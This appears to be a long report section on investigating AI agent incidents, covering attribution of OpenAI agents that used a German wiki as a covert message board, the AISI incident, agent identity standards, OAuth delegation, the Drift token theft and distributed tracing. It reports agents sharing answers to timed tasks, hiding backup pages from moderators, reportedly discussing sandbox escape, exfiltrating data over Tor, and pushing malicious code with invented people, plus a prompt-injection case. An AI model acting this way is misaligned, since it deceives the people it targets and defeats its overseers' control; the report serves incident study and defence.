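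### Tracing the wiki messages to OpenAI

The evidence on DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers, was public from the start. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that agents began posting lists of links there on May 24 and that a moderator removed them as spam on June 2. From June 16, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, largely to share answers to timed research tasks. When a moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order, the agents made backup copies under names starting with ZZZ. The activity stopped on June 22, except for a final burst on July 1 and 2.

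The moderator had therefore seen the agents' messages just over three months before anyone publicly identified their source. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen found the messages in late August, after asking the language model Kimi K3 what kinds of website agents might be able to write to. Its suggestions included early wikis. The four also published their data, so others can check their interpretation of it, which isn't possible with the companies' transcripts.

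They argued that OpenAI was the source based on several clues, which Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* relays from Reuters. A clue supports their case to the extent that it is more likely if OpenAI ran the agents than if someone else did.

| Clue | Other explanations |
|---|---|
| About half the usernames seemed to refer to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" | Anyone can choose such a name; a customer's agent running on an OpenAI model might do so too |
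| Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses | So do a great many other companies |
| OpenAI employees visited the wiki after the activity | OpenAI might have been following up misuse by a customer |
| The agents shared answers to timed tasks | An outside evaluator could have been testing OpenAI's models |

The Azure traffic adds little evidence. The employee visits are stronger evidence, because few people would have a reason to look at a dormant German wiki, but they show that OpenAI was interested in the activity, not that it ran the agents. The timed tasks make it unlikely that an ordinary customer ran them, but an evaluator such as Irregular, which also runs developers' models, could have. Together, the clues made a strong case that the agents used OpenAI's models and a somewhat weaker one that OpenAI was running them. The researchers described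 the attribution as an educated guess, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026).

Reuters, which broke the story on September 4, had further evidence from people familiar with the matter, who said that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks. OpenAI replied that it could not respond to findings it had not seen, but also that the German activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach. The second statement suggests that OpenAI already knew something about the activity. A day later, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026).

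OpenAI's confirmation established who ran the agents, but not everything the agents did. The researchers had only the posts, and Ars Technica notes that OpenAI still held the agents' reasoning. The known dates of the activity also come only from the messages found so far. Volunteers soon found more sites, and Byrd told Fortune (2026) that these pointed to activity before and after the period covered by the original report.

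### Counting from complete records

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, could give exact figures for its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), which Cyber Daily dates to August 4, describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had set up the environment itself, deliberately allowing internet access and leaving out the developers' misuse filters. On July 28 its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour. The earliest harmful actions dated from July 25, so discovery took about three days.

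AISI then examined all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations, spread across 10 runs. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to an open-source project and invented people to press for the code's approval. AISI could state a proportion because it knew how many runs had gone as planned, whereas the wiki researchers could count messages but not the agents that never posted.

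Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. The other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the remaining nine runs must have been Mythos 5's. These actions therefore occurred in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and 1 of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. These shares are not reliable estimates of how often either model misbehaves, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them. AISI attributes most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by a single agent. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution.

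AISI's rate of 10 in 122 can't be compared with Anthropic's 6 in 141,006. AISI gave all its agents internet access and counted failed attempts as well as successful ones. Anthropic searched a far larger and more mixed set of tests for successful break-ins only.

Even with all the transcripts, AISI could not determine when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and it calls the evidence so far mixed. Some of the people the agents targeted had noticed something wrong. A maintainer of the open-source project refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who distrusted it opened it only in an isolated environment. They saw only code and messages from invented people, and nothing showed them that these came from a government institute's test. Before publishing, AISI worked with GitHub, the platform that hosts the project, to notify the affected users and remove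 what the agents had left. Checking AISI's count now requires AISI's own records and whatever GitHub kept.

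## Agent identifiers and what they prove after an incident

The people AISI's test agent approached could not look up who was running it, and anyone could have chosen the usernames on the German wiki. Agent identifiers are meant to show who acted. How well an identifier does this depends on who issued it and who else could have used it.

### What an identifier contains

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID with two parts. The first is a unique string for a single instance, which the paper defines roughly as one user's session with an AI system. The string has the form `system:instance`, where the system half is the same for every instance of, say, one version of a chatbot. The second part is a set of attributes, meaning any information that could matter to someone dealing with that instance.

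In this scheme, the system half of the identifier should change whenever the underlying model changes, because the model has no label of its own. A fine-tuned version should get a new system half with a link to the original. Firm A, the buyer in the double order, would find this difficult because its router, R, chooses among models and hosts, so A would first have to find out which model had served each request.

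Chan and colleagues suggest that deployers start with three attributes: a system card (a document describing the system), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this instance or were created by it. Their example of the last is a scammer whose agent starts sub-agents at several companies to make phone calls. If the telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the call record, police can follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Police could instead trace network addresses through internet providers, and Chan and colleagues conclude that IDs would save time in this case but might not make anything new possible. A user can break the links by copying text from one session into another by hand.

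The deployer would issue the agent's ID and send it with the agent's requests. Auditors or regulators could later obtain it from the recipients' records. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, separate the ID from two things it can point to. *Identity binding* links an agent to a person or company that can answer for it, and *certification* is a checkable claim about the agent, such as which tools it can use. They compare identity binding to license plates and vehicle registries. A trusted intermediary could hold the link between an agent and its user and disclose it only when needed, but the paper does not specify who may request it or under what conditions.

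Agents already carry some identifying labels, but these are hard to use across services. An access token or API key identifies its holder to only one service, so A's key at T can't show that the same agent later ordered from S. Network addresses can change, and several users may share one. With instance IDs, S's log would include the ID of the instance at A that placed each order. If S's software started a new instance for each message, S's records would also contain two IDs for its own instances. An investigator could then confirm that no single instance at S had received both orders, which A could only guess.

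### Signing a web request

An identifier is of little use if anyone can copy it. Chan and colleagues (2024) distinguish three attacks: altering an ID on its way to the recipient, forging one in somebody else's name, and attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections largely prevent alteration, and digital signatures are the usual defense against forgery.

In 2024, the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, published a method for signing web requests as RFC 9421, *HTTP Message Signatures*. If A used it to sign the order to S, the steps would be as follows.

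1. A creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one.
2. A's software computes a digest of the order, which is a short string that changes if anyone changes the text.
3. The software lists the parts of the request it wants to protect, signs the list with the private key, and sends the signature with the order.
4. S rebuilds the list from the request it received and checks the signature with A's public key. The check fails if any listed part has changed.

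The text that A signs might look like this, with times in seconds since the start of 1970:

```
"@method": POST
"@authority": orders.supplier-s.example
"@path": /orders
"content-digest": sha-256=:(digest of the order):
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path" "content-digest");created=1791194400;keyid="firm-a-key-3"
```

A chooses what goes on the list. If A leaves out the digest, the signature stays valid even if someone changes 500 units to 5,000.

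This matters for Web Bot Auth, an IETF working group that began in 2025 to adapt the method for crawlers and agents. In the drafts it started from, the visitor also sends the address of a directory containing its operator's public keys, so that a site can check a visitor it has never dealt with. The drafts require the visitor to sign the name of the site but not the body of the request. Such a signature is enough for a site to decide whether to admit a visitor, but in a dispute over an order, it would show only that someone with A's key contacted S, not what they ordered.

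If A does sign the digest, S can prove that A's key signed two distinct orders, because A's software gives each resend a new message number and therefore a different digest. The signatures would strengthen S's claim to payment for both orders, but they would not show that A meant the second message as a repeat.

### A token that names the whole chain

A signature identifies a key but not the *delegation chain*, the sequence of parties through which authority passed from a person to the agent that acted. Companies commonly handle such authority with OAuth, a standard under which a login server gives a program a token stating what the program may do, so the program doesn't need the user's password. RFC 8693, an extension from 2020, added a field called "act", for actor. One "act" can contain another, which lets a token record a delegation chain.

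Suppose A has one agent that decides what to buy and another that places the orders. The purchasing agent holds a token that names A's head of purchasing as the person it acts for. The ordering agent presents this token, together with its own credentials, to A's login server. The server returns a new token that names the ordering agent as the current actor and moves the purchasing agent one level down:

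```
{
  "iss": "login.firm-a.example",
  "aud": "orders.supplier-s.example",
  "sub": "head-of-purchasing@firm-a.example",
  "scope": "orders.create",
  "iat": 1791194400,
  "exp": 1791194700,
  "act": {
    "sub": "ordering-agent/run-8813",
    "act": {
      "sub": "purchasing-agent/run-8812"
    }
  }
}
```

The "iss" field names the issuer, "aud" names the intended recipient, and "sub" names the party on whose behalf the agent acts, while "iat" and "exp" limit the token to five minutes. An investigator reads the token from the inside out to find the order of events. In this case, the purchasing agent passed the task to the ordering agent, which contacted S.

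In the original example, S's log contained only an access key that a dozen of A's agents may have shared. With this token, S would know which run placed each order. A's software resends after thirty seconds, so both orders could carry the same token, and S could see that they came from a single run. But a run may place two genuine orders, so the token would only give S a reason to ask whether the second was a duplicate. To tell from its own log, S would also need an identifier for the purchase itself or for the trace.

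The chain is only as reliable as A's login server, which wrote it and signs the token as a whole. The head of purchasing and the two agents sign nothing, so S is relying on A's description of its own staff and software. Under RFC 8693, recipients base access decisions only on the outer fields and the current actor, and earlier actors are informational only. A wrong entry for an earlier actor would therefore not block access and could go unnoticed until someone investigated an incident.

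Two proposals would strengthen the delegation chain. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) would require recipients to validate every step and confirm that no party passed on more authority than it had. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) would have the user log in with an identity provider, receive the usual ID token, and register the agent, which has its own token. The user would then sign a delegation token that refers to the other two and sets an expiry time and limits on what the agent may do. A service would check all three tokens before granting access.

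This helps an investigator because the head of purchasing could not easily deny having authorized the agent. The limits could also prevent harm. If the token had capped orders at 500 units a day and S kept a running total, S would have refused the second order. Users are unlikely to write such limits in a formal language, so South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate plain instructions into rules for the user to review and approve.

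### What a valid signature leaves open

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) points out that ordinary key-based authentication does not guarantee who the operator is or that the agent's code is unaltered. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this text. Any further conclusion requires other evidence, even if A signs every order and sends the token above with it.

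| Question about the double order | What S can establish | What is still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whose key signed the orders? | A's published key | Evidence that nobody else had the key |
| Which instance acted? | The run that A's login server named | A's transcripts, to check that entry |
| What were its instructions? | That it was allowed to create orders | A's prompt and reorder rule |
| Was the second order a repeat? | That A signed two messages, thirty seconds apart by A's own clock | A's record of the timeout |
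| Who was at fault? | Nothing | Both companies' records, and their contract |

*Binding Agent ID* proposes to close part of the gap by using the program as the agent's identity. The operator confirms who they are biometrically, and a cryptographic proof shows that a particular program ran unaltered. This would reveal whether someone had secretly replaced A's purchasing software. But unaltered software can still do the wrong thing, as in EchoLeak, where hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft's assistant leak data.

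Chan and colleagues (2024) warn that people who rely too much on IDs that aren't fully secure may accuse innocent users who lack the means to show that the system failed. They write that IDs should probably not be the only evidence in an investigation, or be treated as conclusive on their own.

### Stolen tokens in the Salesloft Drift breach

An intruder can use a genuine credential that was issued to someone else, as happened in a breach in August 2025. Drift, a product of the software company Salesloft, is a chat tool for business websites. Hundreds of companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, and each had given Drift an OAuth token for this purpose. Between August 8 and at least August 18, an intruder used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from these companies' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat researchers said that more than 700 organizations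 might be affected.

Every token was valid, so the intruder appeared in each company's logs as Drift, an application the company had approved. This is the third attack in Chan and colleagues' list, in which a genuine ID is attached to something else. The identifier correctly identified the connection the intruder used, but it couldn't show that someone other than Drift was using it.

Google's advisory, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, explained how customers could distinguish the intruder's use of the token from Drift's own. It listed the network addresses the intruder had used, some of which belonged to Tor, and the names that identified the intruder's software, such as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0". The queries were also unusual for a chat tool. The intruder first counted the records in several tables, then exported them in bulk and searched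 the results for passwords and access keys. The intruder deleted the export jobs afterward, but Salesforce's event logs survived. Google advised customers to check those logs for odd activity by the Drift connection and to ask Salesforce for the exact queries.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, published one of the most detailed accounts by a customer. Its investigators used the remaining logs to follow the intruder from the login on August 12 to August 17, when a bulk job copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare learned of the activity from Salesforce and Salesloft on August 23.

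None of these customers could tell from their logs how the tokens had been stolen. Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, investigated inside Salesloft and found that the intruder had been in Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, and from there had reached Drift's cloud environment, where the tokens were. Identifying the intruder as an impostor and explaining how it got the tokens therefore required records from different companies.

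The method worked partly because the intruder was careless. A program can give itself any name, and this one could have copied Drift's. It also worked because Drift was predictable, so a mass export of support cases stood out. AI agents are much less predictable. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the standards in this field, argues that behavior can't serve as an identity signal for agents at all, because the same prompt may lead to quite different actions. That goes a little too far, since a purchasing agent that exported a customer database would still look suspicious. But an investigator would have more trouble telling an impostor from an agent that had chosen an unusual way to do its task.

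An OAuth extension called DPoP ties a token to a private key, so a thief who has only the token can't use it. It might not have stopped the Drift intruder, because someone with access to Drift's cloud environment might have found the keys there too. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce cut off the intruder by revoking all of Drift's tokens, which they could do without knowing who the intruder was.

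### An agent that did not identify itself

Drift's intruder used a false identity, but Perplexity's shopping agent did not identify itself at all. The agent, called the Assistant, is an optional feature of Perplexity's Comet web browser and can shop on Amazon through a user's account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not authorized to interact with the store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies software to a website. The string would have allowed Amazon to recognize and block the Assistant.

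In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. Part of its complaint, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), was that Perplexity's Assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent. A district court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity on March 9, 2026. The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on August 4 and, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), left that decision in place on September 10.

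The appeals court instead decided the case on the question of who "accessed" Amazon's computers. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the technical design was decisive. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon, with the Assistant's help. The ruling therefore established neither a duty for agents to identify themselves nor a right to stay anonymous. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction* notes that the ruling is limited to the present record and sets no broader principles for AI agents. The case has gone back to the district court.

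Legally, then, the user acted. This matches Amazon's logs, which can show a customer's browser in a customer's account. But if the Assistant bought the wrong product, an investigator would want to know whether the user or the Assistant had chosen it. The screenshots and instructions that could show this passed through Perplexity's servers, and Amazon never received them.

The disputed string would have been weak evidence anyway, because any attacker can mimic a string with an AI system's name (Chan et al., 2024). It would have distinguished the Assistant's honest traffic from a person's, which is useful after a mistake, but investigators would have needed a signature to rule out an impostor.

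A label that lets a site investigate an agent also lets the site turn it away. In this case, Amazon wanted to keep the Assistant out altogether. In The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity argues that Amazon wants to block agents because they don't look at advertisements, while Amazon cites security risks in its lawsuit. Whatever Amazon's motive, a company has little reason to label its agent if the label gets the agent blocked. Chan and colleagues recommend that services instead let in agents without IDs but limit how fast they can make requests, which makes an ID an advantage.

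### Work at NIST and the IETF

The US standards agency NIST began a project on agent identity in February 2026 with the draft paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026). They ask how agents can log their actions and intent so that others can verify them, and how to tie an action to a person's authorization so that nobody can later deny it. They also ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task.

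The project starts with agents inside companies, where the company has more control over them and can see more of what they do. Booth and colleagues leave "external agents from untrusted sources" for possible later work. To S, A's agent is external, though perhaps not untrusted, since A is a regular customer. So NIST is beginning with cases in which one company holds most of the records.

The paper drew more than 600 responses. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* says they helped shape ten design principles that NIST published on October 27. Under these principles, every agent should have its own identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. It should also leave a tamper-evident record that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards don't fully meet every principle. The project's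 final product will be a practice guide, and NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists the project as soliciting comments. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.

In an earlier post, from August 27, NIST had named several standards that developers could build on, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese summary. Some come from IETF working groups. WIMSE covers the identities of programs that call one another, and Transaction Tokens carry the details of an authorization along a chain of calls. Transaction Tokens are designed for use within a single domain of trust, so they would accompany an order through A's systems but stop at the boundary with S. The IETF's work on identity chaining lets a program cross that boundary by exchanging a token from one company's login server for a token from another's.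 An investigator would then need both servers' records of the exchange.

*AI Identity* observes that most of this work treats an agent as running software rather than as a kind of user. The survey describes one proposal, AIMS, that binds an agent's credential to a human or organizational owner. Software identities of this type can identify a single run, but operators often give every copy of a program the same one. Investigators would then be unable to tell from the identity alone which copy acted.

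Federal advice on incidents pays less attention to these records. In mid-October, NIST and two security agencies published guidance for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the guidance recommends monitoring the model, the software around it, the host and the network, but leaves out OAuth grants and API tokens. Mitiga may have an interest in such a recommendation, but the objection has merit because logs of their use record how an agent acts in other companies' systems, and the agent doesn't write them. These were the records available to customers in the Drift breach, and similar ones could have exposed the false tool results in OpenAI's transcripts.

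### Privacy, evasion and control

The privacy objection to identifiers is that they can aid surveillance as well as investigations. Chan and colleagues compare IDs to cookies because companies could use IDs to track an agent across sites and learn its user's preferences. Attackers could use them to pick out valuable targets, and governments could force deployers to reveal who runs a particular agent. In their 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues add that less anonymity could deter whistleblowers.

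South and colleagues reply that a user can disclose only what a transaction requires, for example with verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that a recipient can check without always going through a central identity provider. This helps with privacy but makes investigations harder. If A's agent presents credentials to T and S that the two can't match, nobody can track the agent across sites, but an investigator can't link T's record to S's either. To preserve both privacy and the ability to investigate, someone has to keep the key that connects the records and release it after an incident. The intermediary in the 2025 paper could do this, though it would then hold the information that a thief or an overreaching government would want.

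Another objection is that people with the most to hide will avoid identifiers. They can run agents on their own machines without an ID, lend an ID to someone else or steal one. Chan and colleagues accept that no ID system can prevent this entirely. They suggest requiring IDs where agents can do the most damage, such as for large payments or services that contact people. This is reasonable for banks and telephone companies, which already check their customers. It would have done little against the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they used other people's credentials, and the Drift intruder would have passed such a check. Identifiers are much more likely to help in a failure like the double order, where neither company is hiding.

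Identifiers can also give power to those who issue them. If most services come to expect an ID, people without one will be at a disadvantage and may have to accept an issuer's terms. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that automatically issues free security certificates to websites, as a possible model for users who run their own agents. Free certificates solve the problem of access, but issuers can still be careless. In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues cite TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. A 2009 study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

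After an incident, the issuer of an agent's ID may also be a party to the dispute. A's login server assigns IDs to A's agents, and under the 2024 proposal a company like OpenAI would issue IDs for the agents it runs. Chan and colleagues list trust in the issuer as a condition for relying on an ID, but they leave it to others to work out how to establish that trust. An outside issuer would be more independent, but it would have to rely on A to tell it which instance was running.

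## Passing a trace between companies: W3C Trace Context and OpenTelemetry

To recognize that two orders from firm A's purchasing agent belong to one purchase, supplier S needs an identifier for the purchase or for the trace. An identifier for the agent is not enough, even if it is unforgeable. Companies have had a standard way to pass trace identifiers to one another since 2020, but each recipient decides what to do with them.

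### From Google's servers to a web standard

Distributed tracing developed inside single companies. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) described how Google followed requests through software written by different teams, which could run on thousands of machines in several locations. Each program passes identifiers to the next and records its own spans under them. Google could do this because it controlled the software at every step.

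Tracing was harder for companies that bought their tools, because each vendor passed identifiers in its own way and a trace broke wherever a request moved to another vendor's tools. Google (2019) also wanted to follow requests through components that developers don't control, such as managed cloud services. Google and its partners brought a prototype to the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. According to W3C's *Trace Context publication history*, the standard became official in February 2020, and the current edition dates from November 2021. A second version reached the candidate stage in April 2023.

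### One header, four fields

W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) puts the identifiers in an HTTP header, a line of metadata that accompanies a web request. When A's agent asks the tool provider T for the stock level, the line might look like this:

```
traceparent: 00-5c1f0e7ab2d94c3e8f6a1b7d20e4935c-a1f03b9d52c7e684-01
```

| Field | Value here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| version | 00 | The version of the format |
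| trace-id | 5c1f…935c | The whole trace; it stays the same from one company to the next |
| parent-id | a1f0…e684 | The sender's span for this request |
| trace-flags | 01 | The sender may have recorded this request (00 means it didn't) |

T creates its own span and stores the incoming parent-id as a pointer to A's span. If T then sends a request to another system, it keeps the trace-id but replaces the parent-id with the ID of its own span. The table below shows the double order's path through all the companies. It includes only the first four characters of each ID and reduces the agent's several model calls to one.

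| Request | parent-id in the header | Span the recipient creates |
|---|---|---|
| A asks T for the stock level | a1f0 | b27c at T |
| A asks the router R for the agent's next step | a2d8 | c94e at R |
| R forwards this request to a model's host | c94e | d315 at the host |
| A sends S the order | a36b | e508 at S |
| A sends S the order again | a4f9 | e77a at S |

In A's records, a36b and a4f9 both point to a2d8, the model call that proposed the order. Someone with all the spans could trace either order at S back to that model call. If A starts a new trace for each purchase, S could see the connection in its own records, since both orders arrived with the same trace-id.

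R might not show up at all. W3C allows a proxy to pass the header on unchanged. The host's span would then point directly to A's a2d8, as if A had called the host itself.

The header also wouldn't have stopped S from booking the order twice. W3C points out in its design notes that a server can use a message ID to discard duplicates, whereas traceparent only identifies where a message came from. S would still need an idempotency key to prevent the second booking.

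A draft of the next version adds a response header in which S would send A the ID of its own span. A's record would then point to S's, and A could ask S about a specific operation. In the double order, A would have received this ID only for the second order because it had stopped waiting for the reply to the first.

### Tracestate and baggage

A companion header called tracestate carries information for particular tracing tools. W3C gives an example with two fictional tools, Congo and Rojo:

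```
tracestate: rojo=00f067aa0ba902b7,congo=t61rcWkgMzE
```

Each tool adds its entry on the left, so the request passed through Congo first and Rojo second. The list can hold 32 entries and gives an investigator a rough idea of the route, even where only the tool's vendor can interpret the values. But each tool can have only one entry, so if the request returns to Congo, the new entry replaces the record of the earlier visit. Entries also identify tools rather than companies, unless a tool adds a customer ID to its name.

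Baggage is a separate header for properties that the application defines. W3C's *Propagation format for distributed context*, which specifies the header, was still a candidate standard in July 2026. A could send `baggage: purchase=PO-2291` with both orders, and S could log the number. S would then have an identifier for the purchase, provided the two companies had agreed on what the label meant.

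However, S may have good reason to ignore baggage from outside. In August 2026 the makers of Spring, a framework for Java applications, disclosed a flaw in one of its tracing components: incoming baggage could make an application use memory without limit until it failed (*Micrometer Tracing Brave Bridge W3C Baggage propagation DoS vulnerability*, 2026). According to the notice, applications normally shouldn't process baggage from untrusted sources at all.

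### Where the trace breaks

S can discard A's trace-id without violating the standard. W3C allows a service at the entrance to a secure network to restart the trace with all new IDs, mainly for security reasons. An outsider who controls the header could mark every request for recording and overload S's tracing system or run up S's bill. The outsider could also put the same trace-id on unrelated requests, which would make S's monitoring data unusable.

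Privacy is another reason to restart a trace, because a recipient can use the trace-id to link requests that belong to one transaction. W3C calls this concern "theoretical rather than practical", but Doty questioned that claim in a privacy review in February 2020. His doubt seems justified, because if T and S compared their records, S could use the shared trace-id to learn how little stock A believed it had when it ordered, which would help S in a price negotiation.

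W3C asks services to restart traces as rarely as possible and suggests treating authenticated callers differently from unauthenticated ones. S could therefore continue the traces of regular customers such as A. If S restarts them anyway, it can save A's IDs next to its own new ones. If it doesn't save them, the two companies' spans have no ID in common.

The header may also get lost by accident. Software that doesn't support Trace Context may not pass it on, and the standard defines headers only for HTTP. Other protocols need their own place for the IDs, including the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools. The five agents in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) work together, but they don't pass trace context in their messages to one another. Each agent writes its own log, so someone who wants to follow a request has to join the logs.

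Sometimes the IDs survive in a different form. Google Cloud's own header uses a decimal span ID, so a span that one company logs as 00f067aa0ba902b7 may appear in another's log as 67667974448284343. Some older tools keep only the right half of the trace-id. An investigator who searches for the full hexadecimal ID would miss both forms.

Even if every ID arrives intact, A, R, T and S usually keep their spans in separate stores that the others can't query. A can give S the trace-id and ask for everything recorded under it, but S may refuse or may already have deleted the spans.

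The ID also doesn't prove anything by itself, because anyone who has seen a trace-id can copy it into another request. If A included the traceparent header in the parts of the order it signs, S could show that A's key had signed this trace-id. But the signature would no longer match if a proxy updated the parent-id on the way. The signature also wouldn't show that the spans stored under the ID are unaltered.

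No study or deployment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often traces survive being passed between organizations. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), a paper on accounting for the costs of agents, describes the protocols between agents and tools as the points where records must stay linked.

### Sampling

Recording every request is too expensive for many busy services, so companies often keep only a sample of their traces. Suppose A, R, T and S each keep 10% and choose independently. The probability that all four keep the same trace is

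0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. The probability that at least one of them keeps its part is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A third of all purchases would therefore leave some spans, almost always with gaps. If the four companies followed a single decision instead, one trace in 10 would be complete, and none of them would have to store more than before.

The last field of traceparent lets the companies share this decision. If A sets the flag to 01, the others know that A has probably recorded the request and can record it too. But the flag is only a recommendation, and W3C expects that a recipient may have to ignore it because of abuse, a bug in the caller's software or heavy load.

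The companies could also base the decision on the trace-id. If the IDs are random, all four can keep only the traces whose IDs end in a number from the lowest tenth of the possible range, and they will all choose the same ones. This works even when they keep different shares of the traces. If S kept only the lowest hundredth, one trace in 100 would still be complete, compared with one in 100,000 if everyone chose independently. The second version of Trace Context adds a flag that marks an ID as random, so recipients know when they can use this method.

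A shared sample of 10% still misses nine incidents out of ten. Companies can do better by waiting until requests finish and keeping the slow or failed ones, but this helps much less with an interaction failure. A would keep its part of the double order because of the timeout. S might keep the first order, which took more than thirty seconds, but not the second, which looked normal. T returned its outdated figure promptly and without an error, so it would discard the most important span.

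Sampling spans doesn't affect business records, so S still keeps every order. If S's software wrote the incoming trace-id into each order record and A saved the same trace-id in its transcript, an investigator could match both orders to A's purchase even if S had kept no spans. This adds a few bytes per order and is probably the easiest improvement the two companies could make.

### What OpenTelemetry records about an agent

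Trace Context covers the identifiers but not the contents of a span. Many companies use OpenTelemetry for that, an open-source project that provides software for recording spans and a shared vocabulary for describing them. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the attributes for AI systems, including these:

| Information | Attribute | In the double order |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested | `gen_ai.request.model` | The model that A's agent asked R for |
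| Model that responded | `gen_ai.response.model` | The model named in the response |
| Agent | `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | A's purchasing agent |
| Tool call | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | The stock query; each attempt to order |
| Tool input and output | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | 500 units; the answer 40 |
| Prompt and response | `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | The text that A's agent exchanged with the model |

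The agent ID may not identify a particular agent instance. OpenTelemetry's example is the ID of a configured assistant, which many instances can share. OpenTelemetry also warns that the attribute for the model's provider may be wrong, because many services offer other companies' models through an interface that imitates OpenAI's. A's software might therefore record "openai" for a request that R sent elsewhere.

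None of these attributes is marked as stable. In May 2026 OpenTelemetry (2026) set up a separate repository for its AI conventions, which still had the overall status "Development" in November, according to *The Two-Ledger Model*. Some names have already changed. For example, `gen_ai.provider.name` replaced `gen_ai.system`. Under the transition plan in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, existing software keeps using the older names until its operator opts in to the new ones. A and S could therefore use different attribute names for the same order, and an investigator would have to translate between them.

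Spans often lack prompts and outputs because the software records them only if the operator turns this on. Greptime (2026), a database company, describes this default for the most mature of OpenTelemetry's AI add-ons, which records calls to OpenAI's models. The main concern is privacy, since users may type personal or confidential information into a prompt. An older edition of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* required software that captured prompts to let operators turn the capture off.

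Without the text, A's spans would show that the agent called the ordering tool twice and that the first call failed. They might not show the quantity, and they wouldn't show that A's instructions didn't mention timeouts. An investigator would need the transcript for that. But A would probably be more willing to give S a list of operations and times than its agent's full conversation with the model.

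A span may also show what an agent did but not on whose authority. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) makes this point and cites research in which different delegations of authority left identical records. An investigator would still need the token that names the delegation chain, or another record of who authorized the purchase.

Another weakness of spans is that they come from the software they describe. *ExecWeave* (2026) observes that a span may record only that a program claimed to do something, and that a tool without tracing software leaves no span of its own. The paper proposes also collecting evidence from the operating system, which can independently show that a program wrote a file or started another program.

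### Influence without a call

Even if every company kept all its spans and produced them on request, the trace would not explain why T answered 40. T's span would show that T looked up the figure in its database, but the job that wrote the figure there ran at midnight, ten hours before the query, and belonged to a different trace. A parent pointer records which operation called which, and A's query read the figure the job had written without calling the job.

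Agents can influence one another in the same way through any file or database that one writes and another reads. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated largely through OpenAI's Artifactory server. Parent pointers would have linked each agent to the server but not to the agents whose messages it read there.

OpenTelemetry's span links are a partial remedy. A span link points from one span to another that is not its parent and may belong to a different trace. If the midnight job saved its trace-id and span ID with the stock figure, T could link its own span to the job's span when it answered A. An investigator would then see that the figure was ten hours old. If S restarted a trace, it could also use a link to connect the new trace to A's span.

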